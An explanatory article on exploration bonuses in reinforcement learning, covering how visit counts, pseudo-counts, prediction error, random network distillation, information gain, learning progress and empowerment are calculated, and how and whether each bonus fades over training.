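# Exploration and curiosity bonuses as temporary proxies in reinforcement learning

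## What an exploration bonus is and what it stands in for

Reinforcement learning is machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to collect reward. An exploration bonus is extra reward for behaviour likely to teach the program something, such as visiting an unfamiliar place or meeting an outcome that it predicted badly. Designers add these bonuses because a program that pursues only the rewards it has already found tends to repeat mediocre behaviour and miss better rewards. The bonus stands in for the value of new information, which is much harder to calculate. Designers rarely want novelty for its own sake, and much of the research on bonuses concerns what happens when the bonus doesn't match the value of the information gained.

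### Agents, rewards and the choice to explore

The learning program is the *agent*, and what it acts on is its *environment*. At each step the agent observes the environment's current situation, called the *state*, and picks an *action*. The state then changes and the agent receives a number, the *reward*. *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) gives the example of an agent in state 65 that takes action 2, receives 7 units of reward and moves to state 15. There it takes action 1, loses 4 units and returns to state 65. It takes action 2 again, but this time receives 5 units and moves to state 44. Because the same action in the same state can have different results, the agent has to learn from experience how likely each outcome is.

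An agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, and the agent learns by changing its policy to collect more reward over the long run. Many tasks come in *episodes*, which are attempts that end and start again, like games of chess. For tasks with no fixed end, researchers usually *discount* future rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one. γ can be read as an interest rate or as the chance of surviving another step. The way an agent counts future reward can change which action is best. In a small example from Kaelbling and colleagues, the best first action for an agent that looks five steps ahead differs from the best first action for one that discounts with γ = 0.9.

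In reinforcement learning, the agent receives only the reward for the action it took. Unlike in training on labelled examples, it isn't told which action would have been best. At every step it can therefore *exploit*, taking the action that looks best so far, or *explore*, trying another action to learn about it. The standard illustration is a row of slot machines, known as "arms", with unknown odds and a limited number of pulls. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the longer the game lasts, the more reward the agent loses by settling early on a poor arm, so the more it should explore.

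### Why random action rarely finds distant rewards

The simplest way to explore is to act at random now and then. This works tolerably well when one lucky action is enough to reveal a reward, but it fails badly when the reward lies at the end of a long sequence of correct actions, because the agent has to guess them all in a row.

Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017) illustrated this in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* with a boat on an N by N grid. The boat starts at the top left and moves one row down and either left or right at each step, for N steps per episode. A chest in the bottom right corner holds either treasure, with a reward of 1, or a bomb, with a reward of −1, with equal probability. The boat reaches the chest only if it moves right at every step, and each move right carries a penalty of 0.01/N. The agent has two actions, and which one moves the boat right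 varies from cell to cell.

An agent that presses buttons at random reaches the chest with probability (1/2)^N, so it needs 2^N episodes on average to see what is inside. For N = 50, that is about 1.1 quadrillion episodes (the paper's figure of "over a quintillion" is about a thousand times too high). An agent that only exploits never goes to the chest, because the chest is worth zero on average and the trip reduces its reward. But an agent that assumes the chest holds treasure until it has seen otherwise, and moves right wherever it has learned how, finds the best policy within 50 episodes.

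Exploring only when the very next step will be informative also fails in this example, though it looks more sensible. Once the agent has learned the buttons in the first cell, moving right incurs a penalty and teaches it nothing immediately, so it stops. It has no reason to pass through familiar cells to reach unfamiliar ones.

An exploration bonus can supply that reason, because the designer puts it into the reward itself:

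total reward = task reward + β × bonus

The *task reward*, which papers usually call extrinsic reward, is the reward for what the designer wants done. The *bonus* is also called intrinsic reward or curiosity. The agent learns from the total of the two with the same methods it would use for any reward. Those methods give credit to the earlier steps that lead to a reward, so if an unseen cell offers a bonus, the agent also learns to value the route to that cell.

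The *bonus weight* β sets how much task reward the agent will give up to explore. *Information Maximizing Exploration with a Latent Dynamics Model* (2018) uses a sum of this form, with a measure of information gained as the bonus. The weight is hard to choose. Suppose a game gives a reward of 1 for a win after 1,000 steps, and the bonus averages 0.01 per step. With β = 1, the bonuses add up to 10 over an episode, so winning matters little by comparison. With β = 0.01, they add up to 0.1, which may be too small to make the agent explore.

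### What information is worth

An agent that could plan perfectly would need no exploration bonus, because it would explore exactly when doing so raised the task reward it could expect overall. It would decide using the *value of information*, which is how much more task reward an agent can expect because of what it has learned.

A case with two arms is small enough to work out in full. The agent has N pulls. It knows that one arm pays 0.5 every time. It has never tried the other arm, which pays 1 every time with probability 0.4 and otherwise pays nothing, ever. If the agent sticks to the known arm it collects 0.5N. Suppose instead that it tests the other arm once and then stays with whichever is better. With probability 0.4 the test succeeds and the agent collects N in all. With probability 0.6 the first pull yields nothing and the agent collects 0.5(N − 1) from the rest. On average that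 makes

0.4N + 0.6 × 0.5(N − 1) = 0.7N − 0.3,

which beats never testing by 0.2N − 0.3. For a single pull the difference is −0.1, so testing is a mistake. For two pulls it is 0.1, and for ten pulls it is 1.7.

Testing the untried arm once lowers the expected reward on that pull by 0.1, because the untried arm gives 0.4 on average and the known arm gives 0.5. What the agent learns then raises the expected reward on each later pull by 0.2, because there is a 0.4 chance that it gets 0.5 more than it otherwise would. The information therefore adds an expected 0.2(N − 1) over the remaining N − 1 pulls. An agent that only compares averages never tries the second arm, even with a million pulls left.

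Discounting has the same effect as a limit on the number of pulls. If the game never ends and the agent discounts at γ, testing gains −0.1 + 0.2γ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.9 the gain is 1.7 again, and below γ = 1/3 it is negative, so the agent does better not to test. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) gives a similar example, in which a caterpillar hatches on a weed and can use energy to inspect a nearby bush that has a 10% chance of being the better meal. If the caterpillar discounts the future steeply enough, the best plan is to stay on the weed and not explore at all.

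After one pull of the second arm, further testing has no value, because that pull shows what the arm will always do and no later pull could change the agent's choice. *Model based Bayesian Exploration* (Dearden, Friedman and Andre, 2013; first presented in 1999) builds its method on the principle that knowledge brings no future reward if it leaves the policy unchanged. Learning an action's true value helps only when an action the agent had dismissed turns out to be the best, or when the action it currently prefers turns out to be worse than the runner-up. In the two-arm game only the first can happen, since the agent already knows the value of the arm it prefers. As an agent grows confident in its estimates, the value of learning more drops towards zero, and the agent takes the action it expects to be best.

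An agent can gain a lot of information that has no value because it doesn't affect any decision. Lidayan and colleagues give the example of an agent that watches television. It may well know more afterwards, but that knowledge is worthless if none of it helps the agent earn more reward. An agent that searches a new part of a maze and finds it empty collects no reward there, but the search is still useful because it leaves less of the maze to search.

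### Why the bonus is a proxy

The value of information depends on the time left, the task and what the agent already knows. A bonus instead uses a related quantity that is easier to measure, usually how new a situation is, how surprising an observation was, or how much influence the agent has over what happens next. It doesn't depend on any of the first three factors in the right way. The table varies the two-arm game to show how much a count of past visits, the simplest measure of novelty, can differ from the value of a pull.

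| Situation | Gain from one pull of the second arm, then the better arm | Earlier pulls of that arm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pulls left | 1.7 | 0 |
| 2 pulls left | 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 pull left | −0.1 | 0 |
| 10 pulls left, known arm pays 0.9 | −0.14 | 0 |
| 10 pulls left, a reliable notice says the second arm is dead | −0.5 | 0 |
| 9 pulls left, the one test paid nothing | −0.5 | 1 |

A bonus based on visit counts would be the same in the first five rows, even though pulling the arm is very useful in the first row and a waste in the fifth. In the last row, the bonus would be smaller but still above zero.

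Bonuses for surprise and influence fail in different ways. If the dead arm has a lamp that flashes a random colour at each pull, the agent can never predict the colour, so it keeps receiving a bonus for prediction error. Researchers call this attraction the noisy-TV problem. If the agent can choose the colour instead, a bonus for influence rewards it for operating the lamp, although in both cases the lamp is unrelated to the arms' rewards.

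Even with the task set aside, maximising these measures may not lead an agent to the most informative experience. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) presents a toy environment in which perfect maximisers of several standard bonuses pass up more informative experience that is available to them.

A bonus is therefore a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that the designer rewards in place of the thing wanted. Designers accept the gap because, to calculate the real quantity exactly, an agent has to plan through everything it might observe and everything it would do in response. Even for a row of slot machines, the table of possible experiences that Kaelbling and colleagues describe grows exponentially with the number of pulls. Counting visits, by contrast, takes very little computation. The proxy can also be a good one. In a maze with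 a single prize in an unknown room, any unvisited room might hold the prize, so rewarding the agent for entering new rooms is close to rewarding useful search. The proxy stops being good once the agent has found the prize, because the unvisited rooms are still new but knowing what is in them is no longer useful.

### Four ways a bonus can end

If the bonus is permanent, the agent keeps maximising the sum of reward and bonus, and the best policy for that sum may not be the best policy for the task. In the two-arm game, any bonus above 0.5 per pull for the dead arm will keep the agent pulling it. There are four ways to end the bonus, and each relies on something different.

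Some bonuses shrink by themselves. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes visit counts and two methods based on prediction error as novelty bonuses that decay with familiarity. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the rate for count-based bonuses as one over the square root of the number of visits. At that rate the bonus shrinks slowly, to a tenth of its initial size after 100 visits and a hundredth after 10,000.

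The two-arm game shows how much reward an agent can lose when the bonus fades too late. Suppose the bonus for another pull is 1/√n after n pulls, with β = 1, the agent judges one pull at a time, and the known arm is too familiar to earn a bonus. If the first pull of the new arm gives no reward, the bonuses for the next three pulls are 1, 0.71 and 0.58, all higher than the known arm's reward of 0.5. The agent therefore makes three more unrewarded pulls before it goes back, which lowers the average gain from exploring over ten pulls from 1.7 to 0.8. With β = 0.4, it would have gone back at once. In an environment that never runs out of new states, the agent can keep collecting bonuses indefinitely, even if the bonus for each state shrinks on time.

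Another way is to lower β on a *decay schedule*, a rule that the designer fixes before training starts. Such schedules are common for random action. In one experiment, Lidayan and colleagues had an agent act entirely at random for 20 steps, then decreased the share of random actions linearly to 5% over the next 100. A designer can lower β in the same way. If β reaches zero, the bonus ends regardless of the environment. But the designer has to guess in advance how long exploration will take. If the schedule runs out before the agent has found the distant reward, the agent has to search for it without a bonus.

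An outer procedure can also adjust the weight β to increase task reward while the agent trains on the sum of the task reward and the weighted bonus. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* includes a two-level method of this kind from Hu and colleagues, and notes that no theorem guarantees that the best policy for the task remains the best under the adjusted reward. Until the agent has found some task reward, every value of β scores zero, so the outer procedure has no basis for choosing among them during the part of training where the bonus matters most.

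Finally, the designer can confine the bonus to a separate policy. One policy is trained with the bonus and gathers experience, a second learns from that experience using task reward alone, and the designer discards the first when training ends. β doesn't directly affect the final policy, since that policy never receives the bonus, but it can still affect it through the data. If the first policy spent most of its time at the lamp, most of the second policy's training data will come from there. *Knowledge is reward* (Ambrogioni, 2021) also separates exploring from exploiting, but does so to avoid heuristic bonuses altogether.

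## How the main bonuses are calculated

If a bonus shrinks to nothing once the agent has learned enough, the designer may not need a decay schedule or a separate policy. Designers expect most common bonuses to shrink this way. Whether they do depends on the formula and sometimes on implementation details, such as how the program rescales the bonus during training.

### Visit counts

The simplest bonus uses N(s, a), the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s:

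bonus = 1/√N(s, a)

*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) starts from a 2008 method by Strehl and Littman, which adds a bonus of β/√N to the estimated value of each action before the agent chooses. The bonus uses a square root because when an agent averages N noisy rewards, its uncertainty about the true average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The bonus is therefore largest where the agent's estimate is least certain.

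Suppose β = 0.2. The agent has tried action A 25 times, with an average reward of 0.50, and action B 4 times, with an average of 0.45. Ignoring later steps, A scores 0.50 + 0.04 = 0.54 and B scores 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55, so the agent tries B again. If B's average stays at 0.45, its score drops to 0.539 after that fifth try and the agent goes back to A.

This bonus always shrinks, because a count never goes down. But counts are useless when the agent hardly ever sees the same state twice. On a video game screen, a single changed pixel makes a new state. Robots have the same problem, since their positions and speeds vary continuously. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a simulated walker whose state and action together take 26 numbers. If the designer divides each number into only ten ranges, the table of counts needs 10^26 entries. Almost all would stay at zero,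 and every state would look equally new.

### Inferring a count from a model of what the agent has seen

Bellemare and colleagues replaced the table with a *density model*, which assigns each possible screen a probability based on the screens so far. The model can treat two screens as similar even if they aren't identical. To measure how familiar a screen is, the program records the probability ρ that the model gives it, trains the model on that screen once, and records the new probability ρ′. The probability rises sharply if the model had been trained on few similar screens, and barely changes if it had been trained on many.

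To turn the jump into a number of visits, they asked what count would explain it. If the model were simply keeping a tally, with N̂ sightings of this screen among n̂ screens in total, then one more sighting would change the probability like this:

ρ = N̂/n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1)

These are two equations in two unknowns, and the solution for N̂ is the *pseudo-count*:

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

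Suppose the probability rises from 0.10 to 0.12 (real screens have far smaller probabilities, but the arithmetic is the same). The pseudo-count is then N̂ = 0.10 × 0.88/0.02 = 4.4, and the total is n̂ = 4.4/0.10 = 44, which is equivalent to having seen the screen 4.4 times in 44 observations. If the probability had risen only to 0.101, the pseudo-count would have been about 90.

In their Atari experiments, Bellemare and colleagues gave the agent a bonus of 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), where N̂ is the screen's pseudo-count. The bonus is 0.5 for a completely new screen, 0.024 for a pseudo-count of 4.4 and 0.005 for a pseudo-count of 90. The 0.01 keeps the bonus finite when the pseudo-count is zero.

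In a test of pseudo-counts on *Freeway*, a game in which a chicken has to cross a busy road, the agent waited at the bottom for 250,000 frames, pressed "up" for the next 250,000, and then repeated both phases. The pseudo-count for reaching the top was almost zero at the first crossing and grew with more crossings. It correctly stayed below the pseudo-count for the starting position throughout, since the chicken was at the start about 140,000 times and at the top 1,285 times. But the pseudo-counts were only a fraction of these true counts, and their ratio was also wrong, so pseudo-counts are better for ranking screens by familiarity than for estimating how often each one occurred.

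The pseudo-count bonus shrinks by itself only if the density model learns more and more slowly, as a simple model from the same paper shows. At each step, this model moves its probability for the current screen a fraction α of the way towards 1, and its probabilities for all other screens the same fraction of the way towards 0. If α = 1/n at step n, the model's probabilities are exactly the observed frequencies and the pseudo-count equals the true count. But if α stays fixed, the formula gives N̂ = ρ(1 − α)/α, which doesn't grow with time. With α = 0.01, a screen that makes up a tenth of the agent's experience has a pseudo-count of about 9.9, even after a million visits. Its bonus before weighting stays near 0.32, whereas a true count would have brought it down to 0.001.

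*Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) replaced the original image model with PixelCNN, a neural network that models images much better. It noted that the theory of pseudo-counts requires the model's learning rate to decay over time. Programmers often train neural networks at a fixed learning rate, which doesn't meet this requirement. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) treats the original and PixelCNN versions as separate agents with the same bonus formula.

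### Prediction error

Another approach rewards the agent for surprise. The agent trains a model to predict the results of its actions and receives a bonus equal to the model's error. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes an early version that rewarded the agent whenever the model's predictions didn't match what happened. In what Schmidhuber called "boredom", the reward for visiting a part of the environment fell as the model improved there, and the agent moved on to parts the model still predicted badly.

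Most pixels have nothing to do with the task, which is a problem with the obvious approach of predicting the next image pixel by pixel. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of leaves moving in a breeze, which attract the agent in the same way as a noisy TV.

They wanted the agent to predict only those things that it can control or that can affect it. To get there, they trained three networks together:

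1. An encoder turns each image into a list of 288 numbers, its *features*, written φ(s).
2. An *inverse model* looks at the features before and after an action and guesses which action the agent took. The encoder learns whatever features help with this guess.
3. A *forward model* takes the current features and the action, and predicts the next features.

The bonus is half the squared distance between the predicted features φ̂ and the actual ones:

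bonus = ½‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Suppose there are two features instead of 288, and the forward model predicts (0.6, 0.5) when the actual features are (1.0, 0.2). The squared distance is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, and the bonus is half that, 0.125. If training halves both errors, the bonus falls to a quarter of its previous value, about 0.03. In a predictable environment it keeps shrinking towards zero.

The leaves drop out of the features because their positions don't help the inverse model predict the action, so training doesn't lead the encoder to represent them. Some randomness can still remain. On a slippery floor, for example, a step forward might move the agent one metre half the time and not at all the other half. Movement is the best clue to the action, so the inverse model needs the agent's position, and the features come to include it. The forward model can do no better than predict half a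 metre, so its error is half a metre every time. If one unit of the feature is a metre, the bonus is ½ × 0.25 = 0.125 at every such step, no matter how long the agent trains. A prediction-error bonus therefore rewards both reducible uncertainty, which more data would remove, and irreducible uncertainty, which no amount of data would.

A later version, *BYOL-Explore* (2022), learns features without the inverse model. The agent instead predicts its own internal summary of future observations, and an older copy of the network supplies the targets. The prediction error both trains the model and serves as the bonus, which makes the method simpler. *BYOL-Explore* did better than Pathak and colleagues' method on the ten Atari games that are hardest to explore.

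### Random network distillation

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four reasons why a model's prediction may be wrong. The first, that the model has seen too few similar examples, is the only good reason to explore. The others are that the outcome is random, that the model lacks the information or capacity to get the answer right, and that training failed to find the best version of the model.

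Their method, RND, removes the second and third by changing the question. The agent doesn't predict what will happen next. It looks at the current observation x and predicts the output of another neural network, the *target*, whose weights the designer sets at random and never changes. The target's output f(x) means nothing. What matters is that it is always the same for the same observation, and that a network of the predictor's kind is able to reproduce it. The predictor f̂ trains on the observations that the agent collects, and the bonus is its squared error:

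bonus = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

Suppose the target outputs (0.8, −0.3) for a new room and the predictor outputs (0.2, 0.5). The errors are 0.6 and 0.8, so the bonus, which is the sum of their squares, is 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. After many visits, the predictor outputs (0.7, −0.2), and the bonus falls to 0.02.

This method would fail if the predictor learned to copy the target everywhere, including in rooms the agent has never seen, because then nothing would look new. Burda and colleagues tested for this using pictures of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, varied how many examples of the other digit it saw, and measured its error on fresh examples of that digit. The error fell as the number of examples rose. The predictor had learned to copy the target on familiar kinds of picture but not everywhere, so its error worked as a measure of novelty.

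RND also needs little compute, since calculating the bonus takes one pass through each network and the only extra training is the predictor's. Because the target's weights are frozen, it can't adapt to unusually dark or bright images, and its outputs may hardly vary. Burda and colleagues therefore rescaled every input dimension to a standard range before feeding the inputs to both networks.

In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the bonus rose at moments a player would find eventful, such as losing a life, narrowly escaping an enemy or picking up an object. In one example episode, the largest spike came when the agent picked up a torch for the first time. Events that were rare but not new gave smaller spikes. In runs where the agent received no task reward, its score rose at first because keys and doors led to new rooms. The score didn't stay high, because the bonus for those interactions faded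 as they became repetitive and the agent had no other reason to continue them.

*Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) treats this fading as a serious drawback, because the agent loses its reason to explore once the predictor has adapted. The fading is an advantage if the designer wants a temporary bonus, as long as it doesn't happen too early.

The size of the error varies a lot between games and over the course of training, so Burda and colleagues divided the bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the agent's total future bonus. This makes β easier to choose, but it can also stop the bonus from fading as the errors shrink. If every error falls to a tenth of its earlier size and the estimate does too, the division returns the bonus to its earlier size. The bonus still shrinks if the estimate covers the whole of training, because old large values keep the estimate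 high, but it may hardly shrink at all if the estimate covers only recent steps.

Random observations can keep producing a high bonus under this method. The target network always gives the same output for the same picture, but a television showing static almost never shows the same picture twice, so the bonus falls only if the predictor learns to copy the target on static in general.

*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) introduces a variant in which the target's output is a random draw from a normal distribution. It adds a correction for inconsistent bonuses and a mathematical analysis of how the bonus converges, which the original method lacked. The analysis assumes that the distributions for different states are independent, but in practice a neural network produces them, and similar states get similar distributions.

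### Information gain

Prediction error measures how wrong the agent's prediction was, while *information gain* measures how much the outcome changed the agent's beliefs. The two differ when outcomes are random. An agent that has learned that a coin is fair will still guess wrong half the time, but another toss won't change its beliefs about the coin.

To calculate information gain, the agent needs beliefs in the form of probabilities. Call its possible models of the environment θ, and its probability for each of them p(θ). When it sees a new outcome it updates these probabilities. The bonus is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* from the old beliefs to the new ones, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

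bonus = Σ p_new(θ) log₂ [p_new(θ)/p_old(θ)]

In the two-arm game, the untried arm has a 0.4 chance of being the good one. If the first pull gives a reward, the bonus is log₂(1/0.4) = 1.32 bits. If it doesn't, the bonus is log₂(1/0.6) = 0.74 bits. The average bonus for the first pull is 0.97 bits. The second pull gives no bonus because the agent is already certain whether the arm is good. A lamp that flashes colours at random also gives no bonus if the agent knows how likely each colour is.

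If the agent has to learn the odds, the bonus falls gradually. For a coin of completely unknown bias, the bonus is 0.28 bits for the first toss and about 0.007 bits for the 101st. It still goes to zero, although the agent will never be able to predict the tosses.

Information gain falls faster than a count-based bonus. Bellemare and colleagues proved, for a broad class of density models, that seeing a state once more yields at most 1/N̂ of information about the model, where N̂ is the state's pseudo-count. At a pseudo-count of 100 that is at most 0.01, while the usual count-based bonus is 1/√100 = 0.1. The count-based bonus therefore continues after most of the information has been gained. This comparison doesn't settle which rate of decay allows a guarantee of good behaviour, and the faster rate isn't always safer.

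For a large environment, no agent can list every possible model and update its probability for each. Houthooft and colleagues' method, VIME, approximates the calculation with a *Bayesian neural network*. An ordinary network has one number for each weight. In theirs, each weight has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which says how unsure the network is of that weight. After each step the program works out how a small update would change the weights and how far that would shift the beliefs. If we look only at the means, the result is approximately

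bonus ≈ ½λ² Σ σᵢ²gᵢ²

where λ is the size of the update step and gᵢ says how strongly the new outcome pushes on weight i. A surprising outcome pushes hard, so g is large. But the bonus also depends on σ. With λ = 1 and a single weight with g = 0.5, the bonus is 0.125 when σ = 1 and 0.00125 when σ has fallen to 0.1. The same surprise earns a hundredth of the bonus once the network is ten times as sure of the weight.

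This takes more computation and memory than RND, because the program has to compute a separate update for every step the agent takes and has to store and train two numbers for each weight.

VIME also rescales its bonus, dividing each value by a typical value from earlier attempts (an average of medians), so the bonus reflects how informative a step was compared with others. Houthooft and colleagues argue that this has the same effect in the end, because the variation in information gain goes to zero once the model is fully learned. I don't think the conclusion follows from that alone.

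If the typical gain falls from 0.1 to 0.001 and the differences between steps shrink in proportion, a step with twice the typical gain still has a bonus of 2. The rescaled bonus stops affecting the agent only if the gains also become equal relative to one another.

### Learning progress

In 1991 Schmidhuber addressed the noisy-TV problem more directly by proposing to reward *improvement* in the predictions instead of their error. A second network learned to predict the size of the first network's errors, and the agent's bonus was the change in this estimate after each update. In a partly random world with 100 states, the error on the learnable parts fell up to ten times faster than with random search.

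Schmidhuber, in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, gives the general formula. Let C(model, history) be the total error of a model over everything the agent has experienced. Then

bonus = C(old model, history) − C(new model, history)

Both models are tested on the same history, including the latest step. Otherwise the agent could seem to make progress just by changing what it looks at. If it walked from a room full of static into an empty corridor, its error would drop even though it had learned nothing.

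In one of Schmidhuber's examples, each red box contains a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn, and each blue box contains white noise. If the agent opens a red box and learning the pattern reduces the total error from 12.0 to 11.4, the bonus is 0.6. When it opens a blue box, the new model does no better on the noise than the old one, so the bonus is zero. The agent learns to keep opening red boxes and leave the blue ones shut.

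A powerful model could reduce its error on the history by memorising the noise, which wouldn't help it to predict anything new. Schmidhuber therefore measures compression instead of error, so C becomes the number of bits needed to write down the model together with its mistakes. Memorising 1,000 random bits removes about 1,000 bits of mistakes but makes the model about 1,000 bits longer, so C stays about the same.

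The bonus falls to zero both when the agent has mastered something and when it can't learn it, which is what a designer would want from a temporary bonus. But calculating it exactly takes a lot of computation. After a million steps, a single evaluation means running two models over a million steps of history. Schmidhuber's practical versions used only part of the history. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that no computationally feasible way of measuring learning progress was known, and Burda and colleagues gave the amount of computation as a reason for choosing RND. Work on the idea continues, for example in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026).

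Learning progress and information gain are closely related. Houthooft and colleagues showed that if the approximation of the agent's beliefs is exact, the improvement in compression equals the information-gain formula with the old and new beliefs swapped. They tried both versions and found no significant difference.

### Empowerment

*Empowerment* depends on what the agent can do, whereas the bonuses described so far all depend on what it has yet to learn. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) introduced it as a general-purpose goal for an agent without a specific task. The paper's examples include money, high status among chimpanzees and the number of available moves in Othello, all of which keep options open.

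They borrowed the formula from the theory of communication. Treat the agent's next n actions as a message, and what its sensors show afterwards as the signal that arrives. Empowerment is the *channel capacity*, the largest amount of information that the actions could carry to the sensors:

empowerment = max over p(actions) of I(actions; later observation)

Here I is *mutual information*, the number of bits that the observation reveals about the actions. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions, so the result depends on what the agent could do, not on how it actually behaves.

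In a world without randomness, empowerment is log₂ of the number of different outcomes that the agent can reach and tell apart. Mutual information is the uncertainty about the observation minus the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known. Without randomness the second term is zero, so the agent maximises the first by making every reachable outcome equally likely.

In a 3 by 3 grid with walls around it, an agent can move up, down, left or right, or stay where it is, and it can sense its position. From a corner, it can reach 3 cells in one step, counting the one it is in, so its empowerment is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. From the centre it can reach 5, which gives 2.32 bits.

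| Steps ahead | Corner | Middle of a side | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 cells, 1.58 bits | 4 cells, 2.00 bits | 5 cells, 2.32 bits |
| 2 | 6 cells, 2.58 bits | 7 cells, 2.81 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits |
| 3 | 8 cells, 3.00 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits |
| 4 | 9 cells, 3.17 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits |

An agent that receives its one-step empowerment as a bonus will go to the centre and stay there. The bonus doesn't depend on how often the agent has been in a cell or how well it knows the grid, so after a million steps at the centre it is still 2.32 bits. As *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) points out, the agent can increase its empowerment only by going to more empowered states.

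In four steps the agent can reach every cell from any other, so the bonus is the same across the grid and gives the agent no direction. The review *Empowerment* (2013) calls this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an agent that can do everything from anywhere has no reason to prefer one place.

Klyubin and colleagues also put a box in an open grid. Without the box, an agent can reach 61 cells within five steps from anywhere, so its five-step empowerment is 5.93 bits. If the agent can push the box and see where it is, its empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because the agent can end up in the same cell with the box in different places. If it can push the box but not see it, its empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, because empowerment counts only influence that the agent can perceive.

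This is why a lamp adds to empowerment if the agent can control it, but not if it flashes at random. If a lamp can be set to any of eight colours, the agent's empowerment beside it is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, more than the one-step empowerment at the centre of the small grid. The agent gets this bonus for staying within reach of the switch, even if it never presses the switch.

The 2013 review says that empowerment isn't designed for exploring and describes it as a complement to curiosity. An agent that knows little about its surroundings but has high empowerment has no reason to find out more. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) nevertheless uses empowerment as an exploration bonus. It argues that practical approximations to AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans over every computable hypothesis about its environment, need an explicit reason to explore.

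The exact calculation becomes expensive quickly. With five actions there are 5^n sequences of n steps, almost 10 million for n = 10, and the standard algorithm has to go through them all. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to estimate empowerment with neural networks. One network, the *decoder*, looks at where the agent started and where it ended up, and guesses which actions it took. If q is the probability that the decoder gives to the true actions, then for any way of choosing actions

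mutual information ≥ H(actions) + average of log₂ q

where H(actions) is the uncertainty about the actions before anyone sees the result. The better the decoder, the closer the right-hand side comes to the true value. The program alternates between improving the decoder and shifting the choice of actions towards those that the decoder can identify. A further network learns to give the resulting estimate directly, so that the agent doesn't need to repeat the whole procedure in each state.

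At the centre of the grid, with all five actions equally likely, H(actions) is 2.32 bits. An untrained decoder gives each action a probability of 0.2, so the average of log₂ q is −2.32 and the estimate is zero. Once the decoder gives the right action a probability of 0.9, the estimate is 2.17 bits, and a perfect decoder brings it to 2.32. The estimated bonus therefore grows as the agent learns, whereas a prediction-error bonus shrinks. A designer who wants an empowerment bonus to be temporary needs a separate way to end it.

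### Novelty over a lifetime or within an episode

The designer of a bonus that relies on memory also has to decide how long the memory lasts. A *lifelong* bonus compares a state with everything the agent has seen since training began. A *per-episode* bonus compares it only with what the agent has seen in the current episode, because the program clears the memory at the start of each episode.

Suppose an agent visits each of ten rooms once per episode and receives a bonus of 1/√N per visit, where N is the number of visits to that room, including the current one. With lifelong counts, the bonuses total 10 in the first episode, 1 in the hundredth and 0.1 in the ten-thousandth. With per-episode counts, they total 10 in every episode. The per-episode bonus shrinks if the agent returns to a room within an episode, but it doesn't shrink over the course of training.

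A per-episode bonus makes sense if the layout changes every episode, because the agent then has to search again even when the individual rooms look familiar. It also keeps the agent from wandering back and forth between the same two rooms. But it permanently conflicts with the task. If there is treasure in the third room and taking it ends the episode, an agent that doesn't discount the future will visit the other rooms first, however small β is and however long ago it learned where the treasure was. The designer can multiply the per-episode bonus by a lifelong one. The product discourages repetition within an episode and fades over training.

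Burda and colleagues use the word "episodic" for a different choice. Their RND predictor is never reset between episodes, so their bonus is always lifelong. They varied whether the agent counts bonuses that it expects to collect after "game over". If it counts them, it loses only the time needed to get back when it dies. Otherwise, it treats death as the loss of all future bonuses, and may avoid a dangerous jump that leads to a secret room.

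In *Montezuma's Revenge*, with no task reward, agents that counted future bonuses beyond the end of the game found more rooms, and one run reached 21. The advantage was smaller when agents also received task reward. Burda and colleagues still cut off the task reward at "game over", because otherwise an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and do it again. They therefore had the agent estimate future task reward and future bonus separately and then add the estimates.

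The table compares the bonuses in their lifelong form, before any rescaling.

| Bonus | What it measures | What it costs to compute | Does it shrink by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit count | How rarely the agent has been here | A table with an entry for every state and action | Yes, as 1/√N |
| Pseudo-count | How much one more sighting raises a model's probability for the state | One update of a density model per step | Yes, if the model's learning rate falls fast enough |
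| Prediction error in learned features | How wrong the agent was about what came next | Training an encoder and two models | Only where outcomes are predictable |
| RND | How badly one network copies a fixed random one | One pass through two networks, and training one of them | Yes, as observations become familiar |
| Information gain | How far the agent's beliefs moved | A trial update of a Bayesian network for every step | Yes, even where outcomes are random |
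| Learning progress | How much the agent's predictions improved | Running two models over the same history | Yes, once the agent has learned all it can |
| Empowerment | How much the agent could influence what it observes | All action sequences, or several networks for an estimate | No, and the estimate can rise |

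## Theory of why limited agents need a bonus

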